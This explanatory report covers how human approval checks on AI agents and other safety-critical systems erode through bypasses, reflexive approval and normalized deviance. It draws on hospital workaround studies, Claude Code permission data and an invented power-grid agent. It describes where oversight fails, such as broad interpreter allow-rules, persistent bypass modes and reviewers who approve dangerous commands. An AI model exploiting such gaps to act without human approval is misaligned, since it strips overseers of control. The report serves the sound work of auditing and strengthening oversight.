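# How human checks on safety-critical AI systems erode, and how periodic audits are used against it

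## How a human check works and how it erodes

A *human check* is a point at which a person must approve, correct or stop an AI system's output or action. Many AI systems that could do serious harm have such checks. For example, a radiologist confirms a bleed that software has marked on a scan, and a programmer approves a command proposed by a coding agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. People in the field call this keeping a "human in the loop", and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

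*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a check that runs thousands of times is worthless if it doesn't reduce harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise warns that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Some checks are inadequate from the start, while others work at first and weaken over months of ordinary use without anyone intending it.

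### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI agent helps run a regional electricity network. It proposes switching actions, such as opening a breaker or putting a line back into service after a repair, and an engineer in the control room approves or refuses each one. The agent sends 200 requests a day. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, for example because it would put voltage on a line where a crew is still working. The designers assumed that the *catch rate*, the share of dangerous or wrong items that the reviewer stops, would be 90%.

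Over a year that makes 73,000 requests, about 73 of them dangerous. At the assumed catch rate the engineer stops about 66 and lets about 7 through. In general:

dangerous actions that take effect = requests × dangerous share × (1 − catch rate)

If the catch rate falls to 50%, the 7 misses become 36 or 37. Dangerous requests come up once every five days on average, so the engineer spends nearly all of her working time correctly agreeing with the agent.

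### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The person must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation and about what would help (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so what suffices for a university admissions tool may not suffice for a factory robot. To meet these conditions in a control room, a person needs information, time, competence, authority to refuse, and attention.

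A person checking an AI system's action needs to have the relevant cue, notice it and interpret it correctly, which Gaube and colleagues treat as separate requirements. The engineer, for example, needs to know whether a crew is on the line. The crew list may be in another system, or it may be on her screen but buried in forty lines of log, or she may see it and not realize that this breaker feeds that line. Agents make checking harder because an action that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous as part of a sequence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and multi-step plan, and that current interfaces give little help with this.

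It is easy to overlook how much time a reviewer has for each request. If one engineer handled all 200 requests in an eight-hour shift and did nothing else, she would have 2.4 minutes for each. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops studied people's experience and needs and did not measure the share of errors they caught, but the results suggest that checking every item is among the first things to suffer when time is short. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load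 per reviewer and having the system slow down or pause agents when the load exceeds it.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. They treat it as supporting the conditions, because a competent person is more likely to gain and keep the knowledge, control and influence that the role demands. In practice, competence matters almost as much as if it were a condition, since an engineer who could not have planned the switching herself will struggle to see what is wrong with the agent's plan.

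An engineer can have the authority to refuse on paper but not in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for cases such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores objections by default. In a milder case, the engineer must write a report each time she refuses, while approving takes no extra work. She may then let a doubtful request pass because she can't neatly explain why she would stop it. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions it has staged, since otherwise they can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene.

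Of the things an overseer needs, attention is the hardest for organizations to supply, because oversight work is often dull. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a loss of self-control, a term they use in a technical sense that implies no blame. Conflicting duties can also reduce attention and motivation. An engineer whose manager also judges her on finishing maintenance on schedule has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with safety.

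### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

Human checks differ in when the person acts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range from a human who approves every action to one who only observes, in which case the agent's actions may be audited later.

Where a person approves each action, nothing takes effect until she decides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent that pauses before a consequential step, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Where a person monitors the system with power to intervene, it acts unless she stops it, so her inattention lets an action through, whereas under approval it would hold the action up. Someone who reviews actions after they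 have taken effect can correct only the reversible ones. That may be good enough for a misfiled document, but it does not protect the line crew.

Real systems mix these forms. In IMDA's account of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, the agent may read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval of a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system, is permanent for that project or command, although a suspicious variant prompts a new request. One approval can therefore cover many later actions, so anyone counting approvals needs to know what each one covers.

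### What drift is, and what it is not

*Drift* is a gradual widening of the gap between how a human check was designed and how it is practiced, without anyone having decided on the change. AI practitioners also use the word for a decline in a model's performance as the model or its data changes, which Gaube and colleagues list among the technical risks that overseers should watch for. Suppose new solar farms join the invented network and the agent, built for the old layout, starts to make one dangerous request in 500. The engineer still catches 90% of dangerous requests, but the number she misses doubles to about 15 a year. Incidents can rise even though her check is no worse, so a rise alone isn't enough to tell which term of the formula has changed.

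A check that was badly designed from the start has not drifted either. If the request screen never showed the crew list, the catch rate was probably never 90%, and returning to the original practice would leave the flaw in place. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Unlike a saboteur, who wants to cause damage, an engineer who approves without reading mostly wants to get through the queue. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, describes most rule violations as well-intentioned attempts to finish or simplify a task. The regulator reserves discipline for sabotage.

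Managers can also change a rule openly. The network's managers might announce that low-voltage switching no longer needs approval, and give their reasons. Reid and colleagues advise something similar, with automated policy handling low-risk, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on the rest. Such a decision may be bad, but somebody made it and can defend or reverse it. Rules that should be dropped can be handled the same way. NOPSEMA mentions procedures that would shut the plant down if workers followed them correctly, and advises reviewing them.

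It is sometimes hard to tell erosion from a deliberate change in how a check works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. Those users may have moved sensibly from approving to monitoring. Fewer approvals alone therefore don't establish that a safety-critical check has eroded. An assessor also needs to know whether someone with the authority to make that change decided on it.

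### Three routes of erosion

A check may stop running. A *bypass* is an arrangement by which an action takes effect without the human check running at all. In the invented network it might go like this:

During a storm, control room staff let the agent reconnect lines without approval. Nobody withdraws the permission afterwards, and by spring a third of all switching happens without the engineer seeing it.

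The storm permission may have been reasonable that night. Drift begins when the permission stays in force after the reason for it has passed. An organization that expects such cases can keep an *exception register*, which lists every permitted bypass with its reason, owner and expiry date.

A check may also keep running with little attention behind it. A *shortcut* is a way of performing the check that leaves out part of it, such as approving without reading:

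At first the engineer opens the network diagram for every request. After a few hundred harmless requests, she reads only the title and clicks "approve".

Two different psychological processes lead there. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a signal, here the approval prompt, that keeps recurring without consequence. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system, here the agent, because it has been reliable so far. The engineer can be habituated to the prompt while distrusting the agent, or trust the agent so much that she barely looks at a prompt she has never seen. Sterz and colleagues add that turning to other tasks is a rational response to a system that works well, which is partly why urging people to stay alert seems a weak remedy on its own.

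People also adopt bypasses and shortcuts, called *workarounds*, because the prescribed way obstructs their work. If the approval screen takes a minute to load, an engineer may open twenty requests and approve them as a batch. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's workplace safety authority (HSA), attributes most deliberate departures from rules to a desire to complete the task. According to NOPSEMA, breaking a rule under pressure is usually a one-off, but it may become routine if the slow screen or the short shift stays as it is. The incentives also favor breaking the rule, because doing so is certain to save time and may never cause an accident.

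Finally, the standard itself may move. *Normalization of deviance* is a term that the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, for the process by which a group comes to regard a departure from its own standard as acceptable:

The rule requires engineers to look at the crew list before every approval. Colleagues tell a new engineer that it really applies only to high-voltage lines, and a year later she tells the next newcomer the same.

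An interviewee in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study of hospitals, retold a real case of this kind. A clinician who came from elsewhere found it odd how loosely the hospital handled requests for transfusion blood, but after a while he accepted it as the way things worked there. One second-hand account is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how an outsider can stop seeing the gap between the standard and actual practice. Once the standard has moved, people no longer realize they are skipping a step, as someone taking a shortcut usually does. According to *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, small erosions that lead to no adverse event tend to continue until they become normal practice.

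### Why the paperwork stays the same

All of this can happen while the written procedure and the compliance record look unchanged. The procedure stays the same because drift involves no decision that would prompt someone to edit it. The record also stays intact, but in a different way for each route.

When an action bypasses the human check, it never enters the approval queue. It is also missing from the approval log, so every request in the log still has a human decision recorded.

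When the engineer takes a shortcut, the log still records their name and a time for every request. The chance that a day's 200 requests include no dangerous one is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. On those days, an engineer who reads every request and one who reads none will both approve all 200, provided the careful one refuses none by mistake. Recording how long each decision took would help distinguish the two, and IMDA suggests tracking response times for that reason, but a log kept only to prove that approval took place doesn't need them.

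Where the standard has moved, people fill in the form honestly. The engineer ticks "crew list checked where required" and believes it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations can comply fully with every safety process and still drift toward failure, without anyone being malicious or negligent. They base this on three well-documented disasters, which show that it can happen but not how often. Paperwork may also survive because outsiders expect it. *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare* draws on the theory that organizations keep formal structures partly for this reason, whether or not the structures work. The paper is about bad leadership in hospitals, but an approval step that a regulator or insurer wants to see would plausibly persist in the same way.

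In an *audit*, someone other than the reviewer periodically examines whether the check works in practice as designed. Drift produces no signal of its own, and Reid and colleagues observe that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before any particular failure slips through. Someone therefore has to look for drift, which is why IMDA recommends regular audits to confirm that human oversight "remains effective over time".

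Auditors can read logs, watch people work, and test the reviewer with a *planted error*, a known but harmless error placed among real items to see whether the reviewer catches it. In the control room, this could be a request to energize a line with a crew on it, which the software would block even if the engineer approved it. *Reinforcement* is the feedback, training, consequences or redesign an organization uses after a finding to restore and maintain the intended practice.

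## Finding the ways around the check and recording them

An approval log lists only the requests that reached the reviewer, so anyone looking for bypasses has to start with other evidence. Studies of hospital work describe most of a usable procedure. The investigator writes down how the check is designed to work, watches how people do the work, reads permission settings and logs, and asks users what problems the check causes them. She then classifies each departure from the design as necessary, temporary, convenient or unknown.

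### The check as designed

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied how nurses in two Australian hospitals felt about working around an electronic medication system. To help them recognize workarounds, they first mapped each hospital's prescribed steps for giving a drug, using policy documents, training sessions and advice from staff who had introduced the system. They then shadowed nurses, compared their work with the map, and asked about each departure before deciding whether it was a workaround.

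A map for the invented electricity network might read as follows. The agent submits a request that names the breaker, the reason and its next planned steps. The engineer finds the breaker on the network diagram, looks up which crews are working on the lines it feeds, and reads the planned steps. She approves, refuses or asks for more information. No switching action by the agent takes effect before she answers.

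Under that last rule, every action the agent takes should have a matching approval, so the investigator can compare the number of each. Suppose the breakers' own records contain 6,000 switching operations by the agent in April, and the approval log contains 4,000 approvals. Then 2,000 operations took effect without the human check, even if nothing in the log looks wrong.

The sources for the map may disagree. If the manual requires engineers to look at the crew list for every request, but the trainer teaches them to do so only for high-voltage lines, the investigator should write down the difference before watching anyone. Otherwise she may blame an engineer for doing what the trainer taught.

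### Fifteen workarounds to a barcode scanner

A study of barcode systems in hospitals is a good model for the rest of the search. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the software warns her if the drug, dose, time or patient doesn't match the order. She can override the warning or skip the scan by entering a reason. The roles are reversed in the control room, where a person checks software, but in both cases a busy professional has to do an extra step that nearly always confirms what she already believed.

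Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, combined five methods at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses giving drugs, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, and took part in staff meetings about the barcode system. At one hospital, a team that included pharmacists, nurses, physicians and engineers went through the process step by step and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of which involved the barcode system. At four hospitals, the researchers also analyzed a month of override logs covering 307,698 drug administrations.

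Researchers identified 15 types of workaround to the barcode checks hospitals use when giving drugs. In seven, staff left out a step, for example when a second nurse confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it. In one, the nurse recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven changed a step or added one. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore them on belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

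The override logs alone would have missed most of these workarounds. In the study's list of sources, the logs contributed evidence for 3 of the 15 types and observation for 13. When a nurse scans a barcode on a doorjamb, for example, the scan looks normal. Only observation revealed that nurses carried the scanner into a patient's room while the cart that displayed the alarm stayed in the corridor. But observation missed that nurses gave doses without first checking for new orders, which only the step-by-step failure analysis found.

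Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes: 11 in the technology, 3 in the task, 12 in the organization, 2 in the patients' circumstances and 3 in the surroundings. They included wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, carts that didn't fit through the door, and barcodes covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Most workarounds had several causes, so fixing one cause may leave the workaround in place. For example, 19 of the 31 could lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, lists many of the same obstacles, including poor network connections, unusable barcodes and procedures that don't fit the work.

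Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and for 4.2% of patient identifications. These percentages count only the overrides that nurses documented, and the researchers caution that they don't measure how often workarounds occur. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides (77%), the only reason nurses entered was that the barcode would not scan, which leaves open whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

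The study has limits that any similar study would share. The nurses knew someone was watching, which probably made them more compliant than usual. Practices a hospital had already adopted as normal would not have counted as workarounds. The study also didn't measure harm to patients, so it can't show which workarounds were the most dangerous. The check still did some good, since in a later year nearly 24,000 alerts at four of the hospitals apparently led nurses to change what they were about to do.

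Direct observation can produce much higher figures. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues sent trained observers on medication rounds in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the observers were recording. After each round the observers compared their notes with the local procedures, and found at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7%. The hospitals and definitions differ from those in the American study, so the gap between 10.3% and 62.7% doesn't measure how many workarounds logs miss. Still, an investigator who has only an override log should expect to undercount them.

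The Dutch study is also a reason to record workload with each observation. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8) on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. The nurses' length of experience made no significant difference.

### Permission settings and logs

With an AI agent, many bypasses are in a settings file, where they are easier to find than a barcode on a belt ring. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve a command before it ran. Users could avoid these prompts by writing an allow-rule, which lets a class of commands through, by clicking "don't ask again", or by starting the program in a bypass mode that skips all permission prompts.

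Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June. It also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Only 5% had a rule allowing any shell command outright, but another 43% had one allowing any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere, so Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Someone skimming a settings file could easily mistake "allow Python" for a modest permission. If both percentages refer to all active users, which seems the natural reading, hardly anyone who wrote a rule kept it narrow. The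 share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

The three figures measure different things. The 49.5% is the share of people with a rule, while the 62% includes people who may have used a bypass only once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of them. None of the figures shows what share of commands ran without anyone seeing them, which an assessor would most like to know. They also don't separate work on a live system from work in a disposable test environment. The data are the company's own and come from a post that promotes an automated alternative to manual approval. The post also reports an experiment in which paid testers approved most dangerous commands.

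That alternative, auto mode, has software review the agent's actions in place of the user. It ignores the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An investigator who looked only at the current mode would miss these rules. She should list every rule on file, active or not, with its author, scope and date of last use.

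Approval rates also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and that many set up blanket rules for convenience. But an approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. A user who has allowed all Python commands no longer sees prompts for them, and the remaining prompts may be unusual ones that she is more likely to refuse. Her approval rate could then fall, which would look like an improvement, even though she sees less of what the agent does.

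Logged times can also mislead. Debono and colleagues found that some nurses gave drugs early but signed them off at the scheduled hour so that the record looked compliant. Others marked overdue drugs as "delayed" to clear a visible warning. Staff who supported the system acknowledged that they had to infer the actual work from the recorded times. An investigator can check a sample of log entries against what an observer saw in the same hour.

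### What the check costs its users

Users who are willing to talk can explain what an observer has seen. Debono and colleagues asked nurses when the system was hard to use, what they did then, and whether everyone did it the same way. They also asked when it was and wasn't acceptable to work around the system. Questions about colleagues' habits probably help, since people find it easier to discuss those habits than their own.

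Even so, some answers will be wrong. One nurse said in a private interview that she never used workarounds, although the researchers had seen her use them. In a group discussion with senior staff, she agreed that they were a normal part of daily work. Without the observations, nobody could have told which answer was true, which is a good reason to observe first. Some of the reluctance to admit workarounds comes from fear. Nurses believed that managers tacitly expected them to break certain policies but would not support them if something went wrong. An organization that wants honest answers has to promise beforehand not to use them for discipline, and then keep that promise.

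A check takes time, which the investigator can measure with a stopwatch. It can also embarrass the people who work with it. At one of the two Australian hospitals, warnings about overdue drugs appeared next to patients' names, where colleagues could easily see whose they were, and nurses took them as a sign of personal failure. At the other, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and a team shared the work. Nurses there generally saw it as a simple reminder. In the control room, the investigator should ask how long the approval screen takes to load, how much paperwork a refusal creates, and who calls to complain when a line stays out of service.

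### Why people learn the shortcut

Suppose an engineer reviews 200 requests a day and needs 30 seconds to read each one properly. If she glances at each for 2 seconds instead, she saves about 93 minutes a day, starting on the first day.

The harm comes much later, if it comes at all. Suppose there is one dangerous request every five days, and only one in 20 approved dangerous actions does visible harm. In the other cases, the crew has not started work yet or another protection prevents the harm. An engineer who approves everything then sees harm about once every 100 days. Her chance of seeing none in the first 30 days is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. By then the shortcut has saved her nearly 47 hours.

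A careful engineer with a catch rate of 90% would see harm about once every 1,000 days and would have a 97% chance of seeing none in her first month. A month without harm is therefore very weak evidence that anyone is reading the requests. The evidence is even weaker when people share the work. If four engineers split the requests equally and approved everything, each would have a 93% chance of seeing no harm from her own approvals in 30 days.

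Psychologists call choices of this kind *decisions from experience*, because people learn the odds from outcomes instead of reading them. In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig, Ido Erev and colleagues gave some participants a written description of the gambles and let others sample the outcomes by pressing buttons, as often as they liked, before choosing. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes carried more weight than their probability justified, while those who sampled tended to choose as if rare outcomes carried less. Part of the reason is that participants sampled only a few times, so many saw the rare outcome too seldom or never. Erev and others found a similar underweighting when people made the same choice repeatedly and received a payoff each time, which is closer to the engineer's position.

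These experiments used small sums of money, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally large in a control room where a mistake can kill someone. But the 74% doesn't depend on any psychological bias. About three in four engineers who approved everything would get through the month without seeing any harm, and any tendency to underweight rare events would be a further problem. An engineer hears the danger described in training perhaps once a year, but has 200 experiences a day in the queue that seem to contradict it.

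*When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?* (Tucker, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that managers may not see workarounds or their drawbacks, in which case they have little reason to fix the underlying problem. People use the workaround again the next day because it works in the short term.

### Classifying what the search turns up

Classifying an action often requires knowing why the person took it. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, counted not checking a patient's identification band as a workaround when the time the check took was a suggested barrier to giving the drug. The reviewers also had to look at the stated causes in other unclear cases. The table gives a question for each class, with examples from the invented network.

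| Class | Question to ask | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Was following the check impossible, or would it have caused harm? | The approval server fails while a hospital is without power | Permit it with safeguards, and design a procedure for this case |
| Temporary | Did someone allow it for a reason that will end? | Agent reconnects lines without approval during a storm | Set an end date, or end it now if the reason has passed |
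| Convenient | Does the prescribed way work, but take more effort? | Engineer approves twenty requests as a batch | Stop it, and make the prescribed way quicker |
| Unknown | Is the reason missing or in dispute? | An allow-rule whose author has left the company | Suspend it where that is safe, and look for an owner |

Whether a workaround is necessary or just convenient can depend on how long the check takes. Reading 200 requests at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, which fits into a shift. If a proper check took five minutes, the same requests would take almost 17 hours, and an engineer working alone would have to skip something. A nurse in the Australian study said there wasn't enough time for two nurses to go to the bedside for every intravenous drug, as the rule required, and that patients would go without their medicines if staff followed it every time. An investigator should calculate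 the time needed before accepting or rejecting such a claim.

Some evidence suggests that the reason for a workaround also affects the outcome. Tucker and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 nurses about workarounds and about operational failures, such as missing supplies or broken equipment. They matched the answers with audits of pressure injuries (bedsores) among more than 21,000 patients on 262 nursing units. Overall, they found no evidence that units with more workarounds had more injuries. But among units with few operational failures, those with more workarounds did have more injuries. They think nurses on these units had fewer failures to work around and were more often avoiding the process itself. The data can't establish this, because the researchers did not record the reason for each workaround, and some other feature of the units may have increased both workarounds and injuries.

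The same paper describes an earlier laboratory experiment by Tucker that shows how a convenient workaround can go wrong. Nurses had to give a simulated patient 8 units of insulin, but the syringes at their workstation had the wrong scale. They could walk to a distant storeroom for the right ones or convert the dose in their heads. In one set of conditions, 26% used the wrong syringe, and 22% of those nurses gave ten times the correct dose.

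### Workarounds that keep a system safe

Some safety researchers object to treating departures from procedure mainly as a problem. Erik Hollnagel is a leading figure in *resilience engineering*, the study of how organizations keep working safely when conditions change. He argues that no procedure fits every situation, and that things usually go right because people adjust what they do. He calls this outlook Safety-II, in contrast to Safety-I, which seeks safety mainly by preventing errors and failures. If he is right, an organization that eliminates every workaround may eliminate some that were preventing accidents.

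Hospitals provide plausible examples of ways around a check. The review *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals' adaptive capacity with hospital standardization* mentions nurses who, in life-threatening emergencies, disregarded the protocol for counting surgical instruments. In the study by Debono and colleagues, the rules required nurses to check the drug against the record at the bedside, but nurses left the computer cart outside the rooms of infectious patients to avoid spreading the infection.

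*Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 papers, which reported benefits to patients from workarounds more often than harm. But the review included only papers that took a Safety-II perspective, and it collected perceived effects, not measured ones. It therefore shows that some workarounds are useful, but can't show that most are.

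The infectious-patient example also shows how a good workaround can create a new risk. Leaving the cart outside lowered the risk of infection but raised the risk of giving the wrong drug, as the nurses acknowledged. To make up for this, some wrote the details on paper or memorized them, and sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read the record aloud. These further workarounds may have been sensible, but each nurse had to devise or copy them, and nobody was responsible for finding out whether they worked.

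Even a workaround that improves safety has to be visible to others, because they plan on the assumption that the check is running. If an engineer lets the agent reconnect a line without approval to restore power to a hospital, a supervisor elsewhere may send a crew to the same line, confident that nothing will switch without the control room's approval. The engineer's decision may have been right, but it still puts the crew in danger if the supervisor doesn't know about it. Designers also need to know about workarounds, because they can't repair a procedure without knowing where it fails. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory treats workarounds as evidence of flaws in a system, and suggests that adapting the system to clinical practice may be more effective than adapting clinical practice to the system.

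Researchers sympathetic to workarounds largely accept this. Debono and colleagues call for more open discussion and propose sorting policies by color. Staff may work around a green policy when this is beneficial, and an orange one cautiously with guidance from a senior colleague, but never a red one. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much freedom to give people before anyone has examined the case. There is a good argument for letting experienced staff use their judgment when an action is reversible and does little damage, and report it afterwards. Putting voltage on a line where people may be working belongs in the red category. Permission for a workaround needs limits, because once a group accepts the workaround as normal, it can spread to cases that nobody considered.

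### From interlock bypasses to an exception register

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to manage permissions of this kind. A *safety interlock* automatically stops a process, or keeps it from starting, when conditions are dangerous, for example by closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. Technicians sometimes have to bypass one, perhaps to test a sensor while the plant is running. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires plants to control and record these bypasses.

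Good practice for bypassing an interlock has four parts. Someone with the authority to accept the risk, preferably not the person who wants the bypass, authorizes it in writing. Another safeguard covers the hazard during the bypass, such as an operator who watches the tank level and can stop the pump. The bypass ends at a set time unless someone authorizes it again. A technician then restores the interlock and confirms it works.

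All four parts carry over to human checks, with some changes. In a plant, the compensating measure is often a person who watches. When the bypass removes the person doing the check, something else has to cover the hazard, such as a software block, a narrower range of permitted actions or a review soon afterwards. Restoration needs a test because deleting a permission doesn't prove that the check is running again. A Claude Code user who deletes the rule allowing every shell command, but forgets the one allowing Python, has restored very little of the check, because Python can also run shell commands.

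The exception register holds this information in one place. The following entry is invented, like the network.

| Field | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Check bypassed | Engineer's approval of the agent's requests to reconnect lines |
| Reason | Storm damage; 150 requests an hour, while one engineer can read at most 120 |
| Class | Temporary |
| Scope | Low-voltage lines in the northern district with no crew assigned; everything else still needs approval |
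| Authorized by | Head of network operations |
| Owner | Shift manager, northern district |
| Compensating measure | Software blocks every line on the crew list; a second engineer reviews completed actions each hour and can withdraw the permission |
| Start | 14 January, 18:20 |
| Expiry | 15 January, 06:20; the permission lapses automatically |
| Notice to others | Banner on all control-room screens; message to crew supervisors |
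| Restoration | Shift manager withdrew the permission at 05:50; a test request then waited for approval |
| Follow-up | Third storm exception this winter; design team to propose a permanent storm procedure by 1 March |

The scope and the automatic expiry would have prevented the drift in the earlier storm example. The follow-up line matters because a temporary exception that returns three times in a winter is a gap in the design, and the organization should stop treating each storm as a surprise.

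Someone should regularly compare the register with the permission settings and with the count of actions that have no matching approval. If a bypass appears in the settings but not in the register, they should add it as "unknown" until somebody can explain it. When an entry expires, its owner has to close it or ask for a new authorization. It is easy to track the number of open exceptions, the age of the oldest, and the share of all actions that take effect under an exception. The share is probably the most informative, because one broad permission can cover more actions than fifty narrow ones.

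Nobody asks permission to approve without reading, so most shortcuts will never appear in the register, and the organization has to find them by observation and testing. People will also work around the register if it is slow to use. If half of a company's programmers had allow-rules and each rule required a long form, most of the rules would go unregistered. The settings tool could create each entry automatically and ask the user only for a reason and an expiry date. Only rules that permit irreversible actions would need a second person's authorization. In an emergency, an engineer should be able to act first and complete the entry before the end of her shift.

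The nurses in the American hospitals had to give a reason for every override, and three-quarters of their reasons for medication overrides amounted to "it won't scan". If the reason field offered a short list of specific causes that observers had seen, the people who maintain the check would know better what to repair.

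## Why reviewers stop looking

Closing every bypass ensures that requests reach the reviewer, but she can still approve a dangerous one with the crew list open in front of her. Psychologists have studied four mechanisms that make this more likely: people become habituated to the prompt, grow complacent about the system, overlook things that almost never appear, and lose the ability to judge work they no longer do themselves. The remedy depends on the mechanism. A redesigned prompt may counter habituation, but it won't help an engineer who has forgotten how to plan a switching sequence.

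### One dangerous command per tester

The closest thing to a direct test with an AI agent is an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 post on Claude Code's permission settings. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it could do no damage.

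Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. An engineer in the invented network who stopped dangerous requests at the same rate would let through about 63 of the year's 73, compared with the 7 the designers expected.

The figure may not apply to other reviewers. Anthropic was promoting its automated reviewer, which it reports stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no stake in the code. Programmers might read more carefully when a bad command could delete their own work, or less carefully after hundreds of uneventful sessions. The post also omits how many harmless commands the testers refused, so some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to danger.

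The catch rate also fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop could come from differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the researchers don't say in the post whether they randomized the command's position. Suppose some testers read the prompts and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while others click through and catch 5%, and neither group changes during a session. If 60% of the testers who met the command early were readers, the early catch rate would be 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. Clickers get through prompts faster, so nearly everyone who met the command after 50 prompts might be a clicker, and the late catch rate would be about 5%.

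Randomizing the position would solve only part of this problem, because people with short sessions never reach a fiftieth prompt. A cleaner experiment would have every tester answer 100 prompts, with half the testers seeing the dangerous command at the tenth prompt and the other half at the ninetieth. Either way, fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses in the original experiment, because testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even early on.

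Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. That makes the approval rate weaker evidence of inattention, since even a perfect reviewer in the invented network would approve 99.9% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some of what it proposes. But a programmer may reject a plan because she would rather do the job another way, which is a different judgment from spotting a dangerous command. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates therefore doesn't measure inattention either.

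### Habituation to the prompt

Habituation can start with the second exposure. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. But a weaker response might only mean that the brain has recognized the picture, so finding out whether people also behave differently takes another kind of experiment.

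Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, ran both kinds. They first scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. On average, their eyes rested on 9.1 points on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

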